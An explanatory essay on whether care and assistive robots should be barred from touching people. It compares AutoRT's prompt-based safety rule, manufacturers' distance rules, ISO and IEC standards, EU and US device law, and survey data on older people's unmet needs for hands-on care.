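# The cost of forbidding care and assistive robots to touch people

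## Physical contact in care work, and the rules that forbid it

Care robots and assistive robots help older, ill or disabled people with everyday life. Some fetch objects or give reminders, while others hold a spoon or move a leg. Human carers do much of the same work by touch, such as washing someone's back, pulling a sleeve over a stiff arm, or supporting a person's weight on the way from bed to wheelchair. But many robots that can now move around a room and handle objects come with rules that keep them away from people's bodies.

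A blanket no-contact rule forbids all contact between a robot and people, regardless of the task, the person or the robot's proven ability. The main alternative is graded permission, in which a maker or regulator allows contact in steps. It specifies the tasks, body areas, forces and users for each step, and allows the step only after tests specific to that step. The choice between these approaches used to concern only a few laboratories. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts worldwide shipments of humanoids (robots shaped roughly like a person) at about 2,500 in 2024 and cites a projection of around 82,000 for 2026.

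### Daily activities and the contact they need

Health services measure how dependent a person is using the activities of daily living: bathing, dressing, eating, using the toilet, moving from bed to chair, and walking indoors. The list comes from an index that the physician Sidney Katz and colleagues published in 1963, which included continence instead of the walking item found in many later surveys. Cooking, cleaning, laundry and shopping are listed separately as "instrumental" activities. Many people need help with housework long before they need help bathing.

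For a robot, it is useful to sort care tasks by the kind of contact they require. Housework requires none, and neither does fetching a glass of water if the robot puts the glass on a table. Feeding, washing and dressing require task contact, which is intended contact that doesn't carry the person's weight, such as a spoon at the lips or a cloth on an arm. Moving someone from bed to wheelchair, or steadying them as they walk, requires load-bearing contact, in which the robot holds some or all of the person's weight and can drop them if it makes a mistake.

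A single activity can fall into several of these categories. Someone using the toilet may need an arm to lean on, help with clothing, wiping, and then a clean floor. Rachman and colleagues open their essay with a resident's order to a robot, "Run me a bath". A robot could obey by turning a tap, but helping the resident over the rim of the tub would require touch. In the care home they imagine for 2036, humanoids carry coffee, make beds and collect laundry, while the human staff help residents with their meals and finally have time to talk to them. This plan is coherent and would save staff a lot of walking, but the robots would hardly ever touch anyone, so people would still do all the washing and lifting of residents.

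Some of what people ask of care robots requires physical contact. The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) names fall prevention as the need of older people and mobility assistance as the need of their caregivers. A sensor can raise an alarm after a fall, but a robot has to hold a person to catch them or help them up.

Two other kinds of touch are distinct from these. Incidental contact is not part of the task, as when a robot bumps into someone's hip in a corridor or traps a hand in its elbow. Any robot that shares a room with people can cause it, including one that only mops, so a ban on touching tasks does not by itself prevent collisions. A robot that rarely collides with people may still be unfit to wash them. Comforting touch, such as holding a hand or patting a shoulder, is intentional, but its purpose is the touch itself, and no daily activity depends on it. Someone might reasonably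 want a machine to help them out of a chair but find the idea of it stroking their arm repellent.

### The machines concerned

Single-purpose care devices do one job, such as lifting a person in a sling or bringing food to the mouth. Rehabilitation robots are medical devices that move or support a patient's limbs or body during therapy. Exoskeletons are powered, wearable frames that help patients walk or carers lift. Assistive arms mount on a wheelchair or table, and the disabled user steers them. General-purpose robots, often humanoid, do many tasks and are controlled by a learned AI model. ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, covers some of these machines when they are not medical devices.

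A no-contact rule would make no sense for most of this equipment, since devices such as exoskeletons have to touch the wearer to work. The blanket rules apply to general-purpose robots and related four-legged robots.

### AutoRT's rule against tasks involving people

The clearest example is a Google DeepMind system described in *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024), which collected training data with a fleet of wheeled, one-armed robots in offices, kitchens and cafeterias. Over seven months, 53 robots in four buildings made about 77,000 attempts at small tasks. Each robot drove up to a scene, and a vision-language model described what the camera showed. A large language model then proposed tasks. Under a second prompt, a language model checked each proposal and chose whether a scripted picking routine, a learned policy called RT-2 or a remote human operator would carry it out.

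The team wrote a "Robot Constitution" into both prompts. Its foundational rules adapt Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Its safety rules begin with S1: "This robot shall not attempt tasks involving humans, animals or living things." S2 excludes sharp objects, and S3 excludes electrical ones. Because of the hardware's limits, two "embodiment" rules bar the robot from lifting anything heavier than a book or attempting a job that takes two arms.

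Taken alone, S1 is a blanket ban that covers more than contact, because even handing someone a cup is a task involving a human. But Ahn and colleagues present their safety rules as a description of what is unsafe or undesired "based on current capabilities in deployment", and those capabilities were poor. The scripted routine succeeded in 21% of its attempts and RT-2 in 4.7%, while human operators driving the same arms succeeded in 82%. A policy that fails nineteen times in twenty with office clutter should not be touching a person's face. The rule also hardly limited the project, because the team wanted varied data on handling objects, no one in the building needed washing, and the weight limit would have ruled out lifting a person anyway.

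Some details of the prompts show how far the setting was from care. One worked example in the checking prompt rejects the task "pick person" because a robot must not harm a human. That is right for an arm that can lift a book, but a patient hoist is meant to pick people up. To test the safeguards, the team also wrote a prompt to elicit dangerous suggestions. Its examples include "push chair person is sitting on", which care staff do all day with wheelchairs. The team also cut the clause of Asimov's first law under which a robot may not allow a human to come to harm "through inaction", because their robots had limited agency. That cut is sensible in an office, but inaction is one of the main ways people come to harm in a care home, and a rule that counts only the injuries a robot causes will always favour inaction.

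S1 was also only a line of text in a prompt, and Ahn and colleagues measured how well such lines worked. In ordinary scenes, the checking step rejected 17 of the 31 proposed tasks it should have rejected, and human operators turned down the other 14. In five scenes that the team had deliberately stocked with sharp objects, lifelike toy animals and people, 15% of the tasks that came through were safe and feasible when neither prompt contained the constitution, and 83% when both did. Even with the constitution in both prompts, about one in six of the tasks that came through should have been rejected. The robots worked among office staff who were free to walk past them, and they had separate physical protections. Each robot had a stop button and paused if the force on its joints passed a threshold, and a human supervisor kept all the robots in sight unless the team had fenced off the workspace.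 These measures deal with incidental contact, which S1 does not cover.

Google DeepMind has since produced longer robot constitutions and the ASIMOV benchmark for testing them. S1 is best read as a provisional rule for weak robots, now of historical interest.

### What makers tell their buyers

Most manufacturers' instructions instead regulate how near a person may be to the robot, and several specifically mention the people a care robot would serve. None of these companies sells its machine as a care robot, so it would be unfair to read their warnings as judgments about using robots for care.

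Unitree, a Chinese maker of robot dogs and humanoids, tells buyers of its dogs not to use them around infants, children, pregnant women, "the elderly, disabled people", or in crowds with less than a metre between people. It disclaims responsibility if misoperation harms any of these people. For its R1 humanoid, which starts at $4,900, Unitree asks users to keep "a sufficient safe distance" from people but doesn't specify the distance. Legit, a distributor, bars the use of Unitree's humanoids near elderly people or people with reduced mobility in its *Disclaimer and Safety Instructions*. It also recommends a distance of at least one metre and forbids anyone to touch the robot while it operates. Legit lists the intended purposes as research, education, development, demonstration and entertainment. Even without these rules, the R1 would be too weak to move a person from a bed to a chair. Unitree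 rates its arm at about 2 kg, which is enough to lift a spoon or a washcloth.

EngineAI, another Chinese humanoid maker, sets the longest distance. Its *Product Safe Use Statement and Disclaimer* requires five metres of clear space around the robot in normal operation, which is more than the width of most bedrooms. If older people or people with limited mobility are present, the operator must keep them outside that area and watch them throughout. The company applies the same distance to its 42 kg and 84.5 kg models and gives no test or calculation to support it.

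EngineAI makes an exception to the distance rule, including the part about older people, for handshakes, fist bumps, guiding and similar demonstrations. The operator must explain the risks, obtain the other person's informed consent, move the robot slowly, and stand ready to stop it. This is a rough form of graded permission, but it sets no limit on force and doesn't require a robot to pass any test first. It is also hard to reconcile with a later clause of the same document, which strictly prohibits approaching the robot during use.

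An emergency stop can itself be dangerous when the robot has two legs. A machine's safe state is the condition it should enter when something goes wrong, and for most robots that means standing still. But a two-legged robot needs power to stand. EngineAI warns that an emergency stop cuts the power and the robot falls at once, while a gentler "damping" mode lets it sink slowly as it loses balance. Falling is acceptable when everyone is five metres away, but it could seriously injure a frail person holding the robot's arm. The distance rule for these robots therefore has a physical reason as well as a legal one, and better software for gentle touch would not remove the physical reason.

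*Precautions*, from the Chinese company UBTECH, describes a similar weakness in its Walker Tienkung humanoid. One button freezes all the joints, and a standing robot then cannot balance, so somebody has to hold it up. UBTECH restricts the machine to research and education, tells people to stay out of reach of its arms and legs while it moves, and does not let users with limited sensory or cognitive abilities operate it without trained help. *Roboter gegen Einsamkeit?* (Hitzemann, July 2026) reports that the company also has a humanoid for everyday life, aimed partly at older people, which it presents as a companion that recognises feelings and holds conversations. Such a companion has to be near people, though it need not touch them.

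The *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2025), from the American company Boston Dynamics, bar the use of Spot, a four-legged industrial robot, in homes or near children "or others who may not appreciate the hazards", except as its documentation provides. A later clause rules out "any unstructured use in the home". The phrase about hazards would presumably cover many people with dementia, but not clearly a wheelchair user with a clear head, whom Unitree's wording excludes by category. Boston Dynamics' wording follows the risk more closely, because someone who understands the machine can keep clear of its legs or tell it to stop.

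### A robot for the home: 1X's NEO

Companies that sell humanoids for homes have mostly started with chores. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) describes a San Francisco company that offers humanoids as a cleaning service. Tesla has yet to deliver its Optimus humanoid to customers, a delay Elon Musk blames on the hands, durability and the AI (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (ABC News, 2026) describes home robots that are both helpful and lifelike as "still mostly a pipe dream", although some developers are getting closer.

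1X designed its NEO robot for homes with people in them. The company's *NEO* page lists a height of 5 feet 6 inches and a weight of 66 pounds (30 kg), about a third of the weight of EngineAI's larger model. A soft polymer lattice wraps the body, joint covers leave no gaps that could pinch a finger, and low-inertia tendons drive the limbs. 1X also states that the robot scores below 250 on the head injury criterion, which is calculated from how hard and how long a blow accelerates the head. In June 2026, the page described NEO as "designed for gentle and safe interactions".

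All of this concerns incidental contact. A head-injury score describes a blow, not how hard the hand grips a wrist, how a cloth drags on thin skin, or what happens when somebody leaning on the robot slips. Other entries in the specification are more encouraging for task contact. The hands can go under water, which washing would require. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) notes that the hands have tactile sensing and force control, but adds that the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

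The limits 1X lists for its robot suggest that it would struggle to support a person's weight. It can lift 154 pounds (70 kg), about the weight of an adult, but it can carry only 55 pounds (25 kg). Each arm has a payload of 18 pounds (8 kg), while one leg of a 70 kg adult weighs about 11 kg. A person is also harder to hold than a box of the same weight, because people bend and may panic.

In NEO's specification and pre-order terms, 1X neither forbids nor permits touching people. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) limit the robot to "personal, domestic use only", which appears to exclude care homes but leaves open what an owner may ask it to do in her own bathroom. Buyers see the full Terms of Sale only when they purchase. The pre-order terms also describe 1X's specifications as a general illustration that carries no warranty, so a family could not treat the head-injury figure as a promise.

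A remote human operator may be controlling a robot when it touches someone. According to Fortune (2025), 1X's NEO did none of its tasks autonomously when a Wall Street Journal reporter tried it in 2025. For difficult jobs, a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset controls the robot and sees through its cameras. 1X now describes NEO as autonomous by default, with a remote expert available for chores it does not know. Washing a person would certainly be one of those chores at first. A contact rule for such a robot therefore has to cover the software and also the operator, a stranger who could see and touch the person being washed.

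### Which tasks does each rule remove?

Set against the sorted list, the rules differ most in what they do to work that involves no contact at all.

| Rule | Fetching and housework | Feeding, washing, dressing | Lifting and steadying |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRT's S1 (Ahn and colleagues) | Allowed, except handing things to people | Removed | Removed |
| Robot dogs (Unitree) and Unitree humanoids (Legit) | Removed near older or disabled people | Removed | Removed |
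| Five-metre zone (EngineAI) | Removed unless the person is five metres away | Removed; the exception names handshakes and guiding, no care tasks | Removed; guiding allowed with consent, no provision for bearing weight |
| Walker Tienkung (UBTECH) | Removed outside research and education | Removed | Removed |
| Spot (Boston Dynamics) | Removed in homes, apart from documented exceptions | Removed in homes, likewise | Removed in homes, likewise |
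| NEO (1X) | Allowed; the robot's stated purpose | No published rule | No published rule; carrying limit of 25 kg |

A rule like S1 would still let a robot clean a disabled person's kitchen and put water on the table. A distance rule would forbid even those tasks if the person could not easily leave the room, so it would fall hardest on people who are bedbound. The AutoRT team could let robots work among people because it combined a ban on certain tasks with force limits and supervision. The makers of the humanoids and robot dogs rely mainly on keeping the space around the robots empty.

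The loss in the two right-hand columns is small at present, because no one has shown that any of these machines can wash or lift a person safely. It becomes a real loss once a robot can do the work and the old wording still applies to it. The team based S1 on what its robots could do, so the reason for it may no longer hold when robots improve. Unitree's warning about "the elderly, disabled people" has no such condition, so a better robot sold under the same text would still be off limits to them.

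## What safety standards and device law allow

The main international safety standards do not require makers to forbid robots to touch people. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has had a standard since 2014 for robots that touch people in daily life, and the standard for rehabilitation robots covers only machines that physically interact with patients. A maker who follows either standard has to decide what contact the robot is for, work out what could go wrong, and reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Standards are voluntary, but laws often rely on them, and a maker who doesn't follow them has to demonstrate safety some other way.

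### ISO 13482 and "allowed contact"

ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers robots that directly improve people's quality of life. It sets out three types. A mobile servant robot travels around to handle objects or exchange information. A physical assistant robot adds to a person's abilities and is either fastened to the body, like an exoskeleton, or free-standing, like a powered walking aid. A person carrier robot takes people to a destination. The standard excludes medical devices, toys, industrial robots and anything faster than 20 km/h.

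ISO defines "allowed contact" as any touching of the robot that the manufacturer permits. The definition doesn't distinguish between wiping an arm and holding a person up. A blanket no-contact rule is therefore compatible with the standard, but a manufacturer may also permit a robot to wipe arms if it can show that the risk is acceptable. "Unintended contact" is unplanned touching during the task, which is roughly incidental contact.

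ISO (2019) also publishes a guide to applying the standard, which describes physical contact as often essential to a personal care robot's task. Even a servant robot touches people briefly when it hands them something. The guide advises makers to keep the forces of intended contact low enough to avoid pain or discomfort, and to plan how the robot will begin and end each contact. The ending matters in care because a robot washing someone's raised forearm has to let go without dropping it. According to the guide, a robot can reach a safe state by slowing down or steering away as well as by stopping.

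The guide's division of responsibility may help to explain why makers prefer to forbid contact. ISO assumes that the manufacturer is fully responsible for what the robot does autonomously, and that a user who follows the intended use is not. A company that lists washing as an intended use is therefore responsible for every bad decision the robot makes in the shower, while one whose manual forbids washing can call an accident there misuse. This defence is limited because the maker's risk assessment must also cover reasonably foreseeable misuse. For example, someone unsteady on their feet will predictably grab the nearest solid object, which will sometimes be the robot.

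ISO 13482 also requires makers to reduce risk in a fixed order. They must start with inherently safe design, such as light limbs and joints that cannot trap a finger, then add protective measures, such as sensors that slow the robot near a person, and finally provide information for use, such as warnings in the manual. ISO uses this order because design features tend to keep working, while safeguards can fail and people may not follow instructions. The soft body and covered joints of 1X's NEO are examples of inherently safe design. The one-metre and five-metre distances in the makers' manuals are information for use, the weakest of the three steps, and are weaker still where a resident has dementia and cannot remember them.

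ISO acknowledged in the opening pages of the 2014 edition that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits for impacts existed yet. It expected a later edition to include fuller figures for children, older people and pregnant women. Numerical limits on force and pressure followed for industrial robots in 2016, and *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) traces how they entered the main industrial standard. A maker of care robots who borrows figures from elsewhere has to show that they are appropriate, which is hard if the robot will touch frail people and much easier if it will only deliver water.

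### The revision

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* will replace the 2014 edition of ISO 13482. ISO registered the final draft on 24 July 2025 and still listed it as in the approval phase in June 2026. *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, a webinar page from the testing company Intertek, already refers to an "updated EN ISO 13482:2026 standard", which suggests, but does not confirm, publication in 2026.

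ISO's 2024 draft of the same document shows the changes. National standards bodies voted on the draft between August and November of that year, and the final version may differ. Its sections on collisions, physical contact during interaction and control of force do not suggest a ban on contact, and it keeps the definition under which the manufacturer decides what contact to allow.

The draft covers wearable robots in more detail than the old edition. It has sections on joint injuries from assistance that exceeds a person's range of motion, and on robot motion that is out of sync with the wearer's. It also defines a "low-power wearable robot" as one that the user can overpower. Whether a robot qualifies depends heavily on the user's strength, since an engineer in her thirties could push back against a motor that would pin the arm of a frail man of 85.

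The committee removed the clauses on person carrier robots from the draft, which now, according to its scope, provides no requirements for transporting people. A humanoid that lifts someone out of bed and carries them to a chair would probably not be covered. ISO would not be prohibiting the task, but the maker would lose a ready-made set of requirements for one of the most dangerous kinds of contact. It would have to work from general principles of machine safety or treat the robot as a medical device.

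The position of powered walking aids is less clear. The 2014 edition counts them as physical assistant robots, but according to the draft's foreword that category is now called wearable robots, and walking aids are not worn. They presumably come under the general requirements for mobile robots.

The draft's introduction and scope no longer include the warning about missing data or the hope of better figures for older people. Its nine technical annexes include examples for braking distance and for boarding lifts (elevators), but none on pain or injury limits. Makers are still told, in a footnote, to consider whether some figures in related standards suit older people and children. After more than ten years, makers still seem to be responsible for finding suitable figures.

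### What critics find missing

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, criticises the revision in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). He argues that safety is not a fixed property of the machine, because robot and person change each other's behaviour. For example, an older man might jerk away from an arm coming towards his face and fall off his chair without the arm's force sensors recording anything. In Lee's view, the standard recognises hazards of this kind, including unpredictable behaviour and wrong autonomous decisions, but has no binding criteria, test methods or means of enforcement for them.

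The 2014 edition of the ISO standard already lists methods of verification such as practical tests, measurement and examination of software, though the article's introduction can give the impression that ISO offers no tests at all. Lee makes the narrower and more convincing complaint that ISO can tell a maker to check a braking distance but has no agreed test of how a frightened or confused person will react to being touched.

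He also objects that older adults, often the main intended users of care robots, are not systematically represented in the groups that write the standard. He asks, "Whose gait sets the baseline?" A committee has to assume some normal user, and if it assumes a healthy adult, it may approve a robot that is too fast or too strong for the people who need it. A committee with no disabled members might also forbid a kind of help that many disabled people would accept despite its risks.

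Lee is sceptical of making home robots safe by restricting the conditions in which they work, because a robot that is safe only with healthy adults in standard rooms is hardly a home robot. His objection applies to some extent to graded permission, which also restricts those conditions. But a robot can do chores throughout the house while having permission to wash only one person's forearms, in one chair. This preserves most of the value of the chores and makes the tests for washing manageable.

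An earlier paper, *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* (Salvini, Paez Granados and Billard, 2021), found that the 2014 edition lacks requirements to protect pedestrians and bystanders. The edition implicitly treats homes and offices as having the same hazards as public spaces, so it does not address crowds, social norms about distance, or people who misbehave towards robots. A care home is somewhere between a home and a public space, because its corridors contain visitors, other residents and occasionally someone who will hit a robot. The criticism supports better protection against incidental contact.

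The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) addressed older users more directly in IEC 63310, published in 2025, which sets functional performance criteria for robots that support them in connected homes. Performance has to be assessed separately from safety, since a feeding robot could be gentle and still spill much of the food.

### European machinery law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive, does not forbid robots to touch people. Under it, makers must prevent hazardous contact and psychological stress from interacting with the machine, in ways suited to machines that share a space with people or work directly with them.

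ISO's revision could make it easier for makers to show that their robots comply with EU law. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, products that follow it benefit from a "presumption of conformity" with the matching legal requirements, according to a listing of the European version of ISO's draft. The draft includes an annex that relates its clauses to the new Regulation. But the presumption would not cover a hazard that the standard leaves out. If the final text has no requirements for transporting people, a company whose robot carries them would need to use another standard or make its own full argument that the robot complies.

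The Regulation also requires an independent body to assess systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform safety functions. This could affect general-purpose robots that rely on a learned model to limit how hard their hands press. A maker could probably avoid this assessment by having a separate, conventional controller enforce the force limit while the learned model chooses the movements. This would be good engineering anyway for a robot that touches skin. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the requirement covers models that the maker freezes before sale, since these no longer evolve in the home.

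### Robots that have to balance

*Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026), a release from the International Federation of Robotics, puts 2025 sales of full-size humanoids at about 7,000. The federation names safety standards among the obstacles to wider use. For a humanoid that would hold or support people, the most serious missing standard concerns balance. ISO 13482 has requirements for stability, but in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather, of the standards body ASTM International, told a workshop in October 2025 that no current standard fully addressed the risks of dynamic balance.

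Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* describes an ISO working group that began developing a standard in July 2025 for industrial mobile robots that stay upright by continuous active control. Werner's *Global Initiative Plans ISO Safety Standards for Humanoid Robots* reports a multi-year plan and a meeting of 40 to 50 experts in Barcelona. A broader ISO document, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, would set requirements common to industrial and service robots, and was still a working draft in April 2026.

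Novanta, which supplies parts to robot makers, says the group's scope is industrial robots. A workplace can exclude the public and train everyone who enters, whereas ISO's working draft describes service robots as usable by people of any age or ability. Makers of home humanoids may therefore wait years for a standard covering two-legged robots near frail people. Until then, there is a good case for forbidding these robots to bear anyone's weight. The case is weaker for robots on a stable wheeled base and does not apply to robotic arms clamped to a table.

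### The medical route

A maker can also sell its robot as a medical device. IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (IEC 80601-2-78, 2019) applies to robots that physically interact with patients who have an impairment. The robot must support or perform rehabilitation, assessment, compensation or alleviation related to the patient's movement, "as intended by the manufacturer". A no-contact rule would therefore remove a robot from the standard's scope. For personal care robots, IEC refers makers to ISO 13482.

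VDE's *Particular requirements for basic safety and essential performance of medical robots* (2021), the German edition, traces both standards to a working group that started with personal care robots in October 2006. It also says that the scientific foundation of safe use "is still being expanded". IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2024), the amended edition, compares different stopping procedures and includes requirements for use in the home and examples in which the patient, a human operator and the robot share control.

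Device law sets how much evidence a maker needs before selling a device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes by risk. It exempts most class I devices from review before sale. Most class II devices need clearance, usually by comparison with a device already on the market, and class III devices generally need full approval. Touching the patient does not by itself put a device in a high-risk class. The FDA places simple eating, dressing and grooming aids in class I and mains-powered patient lifts in class II.

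ReWalk, a motorised frame that moves the legs of people with paraplegia, shows how the process can work for load-bearing equipment. No comparable device was on the US market, so the FDA created a new class II category for it in June 2014, after reviewing tests of the hardware, software, battery and durability and clinical data from 30 participants. The FDA allowed people with injuries in the lower part of the spine to use the frame with a specially trained companion, but restricted people with somewhat higher injuries to using it in rehabilitation institutions. It did not allow anyone to climb stairs in the frame until 2023, when it cleared the device for stairs and kerbs. The FDA also ordered a study of accidents and training after sale, and in 2015 it sent the company a warning letter because the study was late.

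This is close to graded permission. The regulator specified the users, the setting and the task, and allowed a further task nine years later. The late study shows that the conditions need enforcing. ReWalk is also a limited precedent, because it does one job for a wearer who understands it and can hold crutches. A regulator would have to test much more in a general-purpose robot that washes someone with dementia.

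The EU has four classes of medical device: I, IIa, IIb and III. Makers can generally certify class I devices themselves, while devices in the higher classes need certification from an independent "notified body". Every device needs a clinical evaluation, though the depth varies.

### One walking robot under two regimes

A motorised cane on wheels that senses when its user leans and pushes back to steady them can be classified differently depending on what the company sells it for. If the company sells it to help older people get to the kitchen, it fits ISO's 2014 category of physical assistant robots, whose examples include powered walking aids. If the company sells it to retrain walking after a stroke, it becomes a medical device, even with the same handle, motor and force on the user's wrist. IEC's examples include a cane-type robot for rehabilitation of walking.

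| | Sold for daily help | Sold for therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Intended user | A lay person | A patient with an impairment |
| Safety standard | ISO 13482 | IEC 80601-2-78 |
| Check before sale in the EU | Usually the maker's own assessment, under machinery law | Medical device law, with a notified body above class I |
| Check before sale in the US | No medical device review | FDA rules for the device's class |
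| Clinical evidence | No general requirement | Required in the EU; varies by device in the US |

The manufacturer chooses a robot's intended use, which largely determines whether it is classed as a personal care robot or a medical one. But it cannot avoid medical law just by leaving out the word "therapy". Under ISO's guide, compensating for a disability is also a medical purpose, so an exoskeleton is a medical robot if it compensates for disabled limbs and a personal care robot if it enhances a healthy person's strength. For a robotic cane, "helps you walk to the kitchen" may be a claim of daily help, while "makes up for weakness after your stroke" is probably a medical claim, though many 85-year-olds would buy the cane for both reasons.

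The guide lists a robot that transfers a patient between bed and wheelchair as medical. It treats an exoskeleton worn by a carer who lifts the same patient as a physical assistant robot, though the patient could fall in either case. A robot with several uses may have to meet both sets of standards. The guide's example is a robot that serves food and also dispenses medication. Any person or company that changes a robot's software to give it a medical task beyond the maker's limits has to make a new risk assessment. A humanoid that learns new tasks through updates could need these assessments regularly.

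Even full compliance leaves much of the judgment with the maker. Under ISO 13482, whether a risk is acceptable depends on the application and the intended use, both of which the maker defines. IEC states that it does not certify products itself and takes no responsibility for the bodies that do. A certificate for the motorised cane would show that its maker had followed an accepted process for a stated kind of user and may therefore sell the cane for that use. The 2014 standard lacked the measurements needed to judge whether the cane is safe for a particular woman with thin skin and brittle wrists.

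## Surveys of need: which help requires touch, and from whom people want it

Neither the standards nor device law requires makers to prevent their robots from touching people, so a blanket no-contact rule is usually the maker's own choice. How much people lose from such a rule depends on how much of the help they need involves touch, and on whether they would accept that touch from a machine. Surveys measure the need fairly well but are less reliable on what people would accept.

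### How much help involves touch

Much of the evidence on need comes from the US National Health and Aging Trends Study (NHATS), whose interviewers have visited a national sample of people aged 65 and over each year since 2011. ASPE's *Disability and Care Needs of Older Americans* (2014), an analysis of the first round for the US health department, estimates that nearly 11 million older Americans received help with a daily activity in the previous month. About 3.3 million received help only with household activities. The other 7.7 million received help with self-care or moving about, or lived in a nursing home. A robot that may never touch anyone could therefore take over all the help for at most three in ten of these people, and only part of it for the rest.

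The figure of 7.7 million somewhat overstates the need for touch, because ASPE counts leaving the house as a mobility activity, and help with that may mean only holding a door.

People who had help with three or more self-care or mobility activities received an average of 323 hours of help a month from family, friends and paid helpers, excluding the staff of residential homes. People who had help only with household tasks received an average of 90. NHATS recorded only each helper's total hours, so ASPE could not separate time spent on washing, for example, from time spent on cooking. But if housework and errands take 90 hours a month for everyone who gets help, and all the time above that is hands-on care, then hands-on care makes up a little under half of all the hours.

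That estimate is crude, and these data can't support anything much more precise than "somewhere around half". Frail people create more laundry, and some of the extra hours are probably spent sitting with someone who can't be left alone, so the true share for hands-on care in private homes may be lower. But the calculation leaves out nursing homes, where residents need a lot of washing and lifting.

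Simpler devices can also meet some of the need. Freedman, Cornman and Kasper (2021), in *National Health and Aging Trends Study Trends Chart Book*, followed Americans aged 70 and over who lived outside nursing homes. Between 2011 and 2020, the share who had help with self-care or mobility stayed at about one in five, while the share who used devices to manage these activities without difficulty rose from 30% to 39%. More homes also acquired modifications for bathing and using the toilet. A grab rail beside the bath lets some people wash without being touched, and it costs much less than a robot. But rails and walking frames work only for people who can still grip and stand. In ASPE's figures, 11% of people aged 65 to 69 had help with self-care or mobility, compared with 62% of those aged 90 and over.

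### When help does not come

NHATS measures unmet need by its consequences. Interviewers ask whether, in the past month, the person had to stay in bed, went without washing, dressing or eating, wet or soiled their clothes, or had another setback because an activity was too hard to do alone or nobody was there to help. ASPE found that 32% of people who had difficulty or received help had experienced at least one of these consequences. The most common were wetting or soiling clothes, being stuck indoors, being unable to get around inside the home, and making mistakes with medicines.

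A robot that can't touch people could help with the medicines by giving reminders, but it could do little for someone who needs physical support to get to the toilet. Other setbacks on the list are harder to classify. A person may go without eating because nobody brought a meal, which a no-contact robot could fix, or because nobody was there to feed them.

Nearly 60% of people with paid carers from outside a residential home still reported at least one of these setbacks. Paid care probably didn't cause the setbacks, since people who pay for help tend to need more of it. But paid carers often visit at fixed times, and people also need the toilet between visits.

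Unmet need also comes and goes. *Change in Unmet Needs Status for Daily Mobility and Self-Care Activities* (Sands, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compared NHATS interviews from 2011 to 2014. Only 3% of people who needed help with mobility, and 1% of those who needed help with self-care, reported unmet need every time. About a quarter of each group got worse between interviews, while the unmet needs of a smaller share resolved. Most of these people evidently had helpers, but the help had gaps. A robot that is in the house all night would be well suited to filling such gaps, provided it could help physically as well as call someone.

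The people most likely to lack the help they need are also difficult for a robot to serve. *Risks and Health Outcomes of New Onset of Unmet Needs for Help* (Sands, Khan and Du, 2023) found that new unmet needs in mobility were more likely among people over 80, people with several limitations, and people with dementia. *The Epidemiology of the Long-Term Care Needs and Unmet Needs* reports that older US veterans with unmet need had an average of 4.5 problems with activities of daily living, compared with 3.4 for those with enough help. A robot that could wash only an alert person with one weak arm would therefore leave much of this need unmet.

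Falls are also relevant to the need for touch, though less directly. *Data At-A-Glance* (National Core Indicators, 2026), a 2024–25 survey of Americans who use ageing and disability services, reports that a quarter had fallen more than twice in six months. It links falls to unmet needs for home modifications, devices and support. But falls have many other causes, and the survey doesn't show how many a steadying arm would have prevented.

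One recent survey favours robots that do only chores. The Urban Institute, a research organisation, ran it in December 2025, and the Massachusetts Healthy Aging Collaborative summarises it in *Urban Institute* (2026). Among disabled Americans aged 60 and over, 22.9% had gone without help they needed with household tasks at some point in the past year, while 7.7% had gone without needed personal care, which here includes managing medicines. By that count, a robot that cleans and cooks but touches nobody would address a shortage about three times as common.

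The ratio is not the same everywhere. *Unmet need for assistance with activities of daily life among older adults*, a national survey from Brazil, found that unmet need for basic care and for household help each affected about 1.7% of all older people. Among people who needed help, 10.9% lacked it for bathing, 11.7% for eating, 9.7% for using the toilet, 15.0% for getting in and out of bed, and 15.9% for walking. The last two tasks are the most likely to require contact that supports the person's weight.

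Counting people also ignores how much harm each shortage does. A person can live with a dirty floor for a week, but an hour in wet clothes is already bad, and for someone with fragile skin it can lead to a sore. A no-contact rule lets robots relieve the shortage of help with housework, which more Americans report, but not the shortage of help with personal care, which does more harm per hour.

### Strain and shortage among carers

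Families do most of this work. ASPE found that 95% of older Americans who received help outside nursing homes got at least some of it from unpaid helpers. For those with the greatest needs, these helpers provided 253 of the 323 monthly hours of help.

Hancock and Czaja (2023), in *Activities of Daily Living (ADL) Neglect in Individuals with Dementia*, surveyed 244 family carers. Bathing was the most common need, followed by dressing and using the toilet. The carers ranked toileting and bathing as the most bothersome tasks, but on the whole they rated the tasks between "not at all" and "a little" upsetting. About one in ten of the people they cared for had a basic need that went unmet.

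In August and September 2026, researchers at Kyung Hee University in South Korea surveyed 115 nursing home workers. The workers rated moving and transferring residents as the most burdensome part of their job, at 72.3 out of 100, according to The Korea Daily. When asked what a robot should do, 39.1% chose walking beside residents and supporting them so that they don't fall, more than chose any other task. In a separate survey, staff who already had muscle or joint pain put turning people in bed, bathing them and helping them move near the top of their list.

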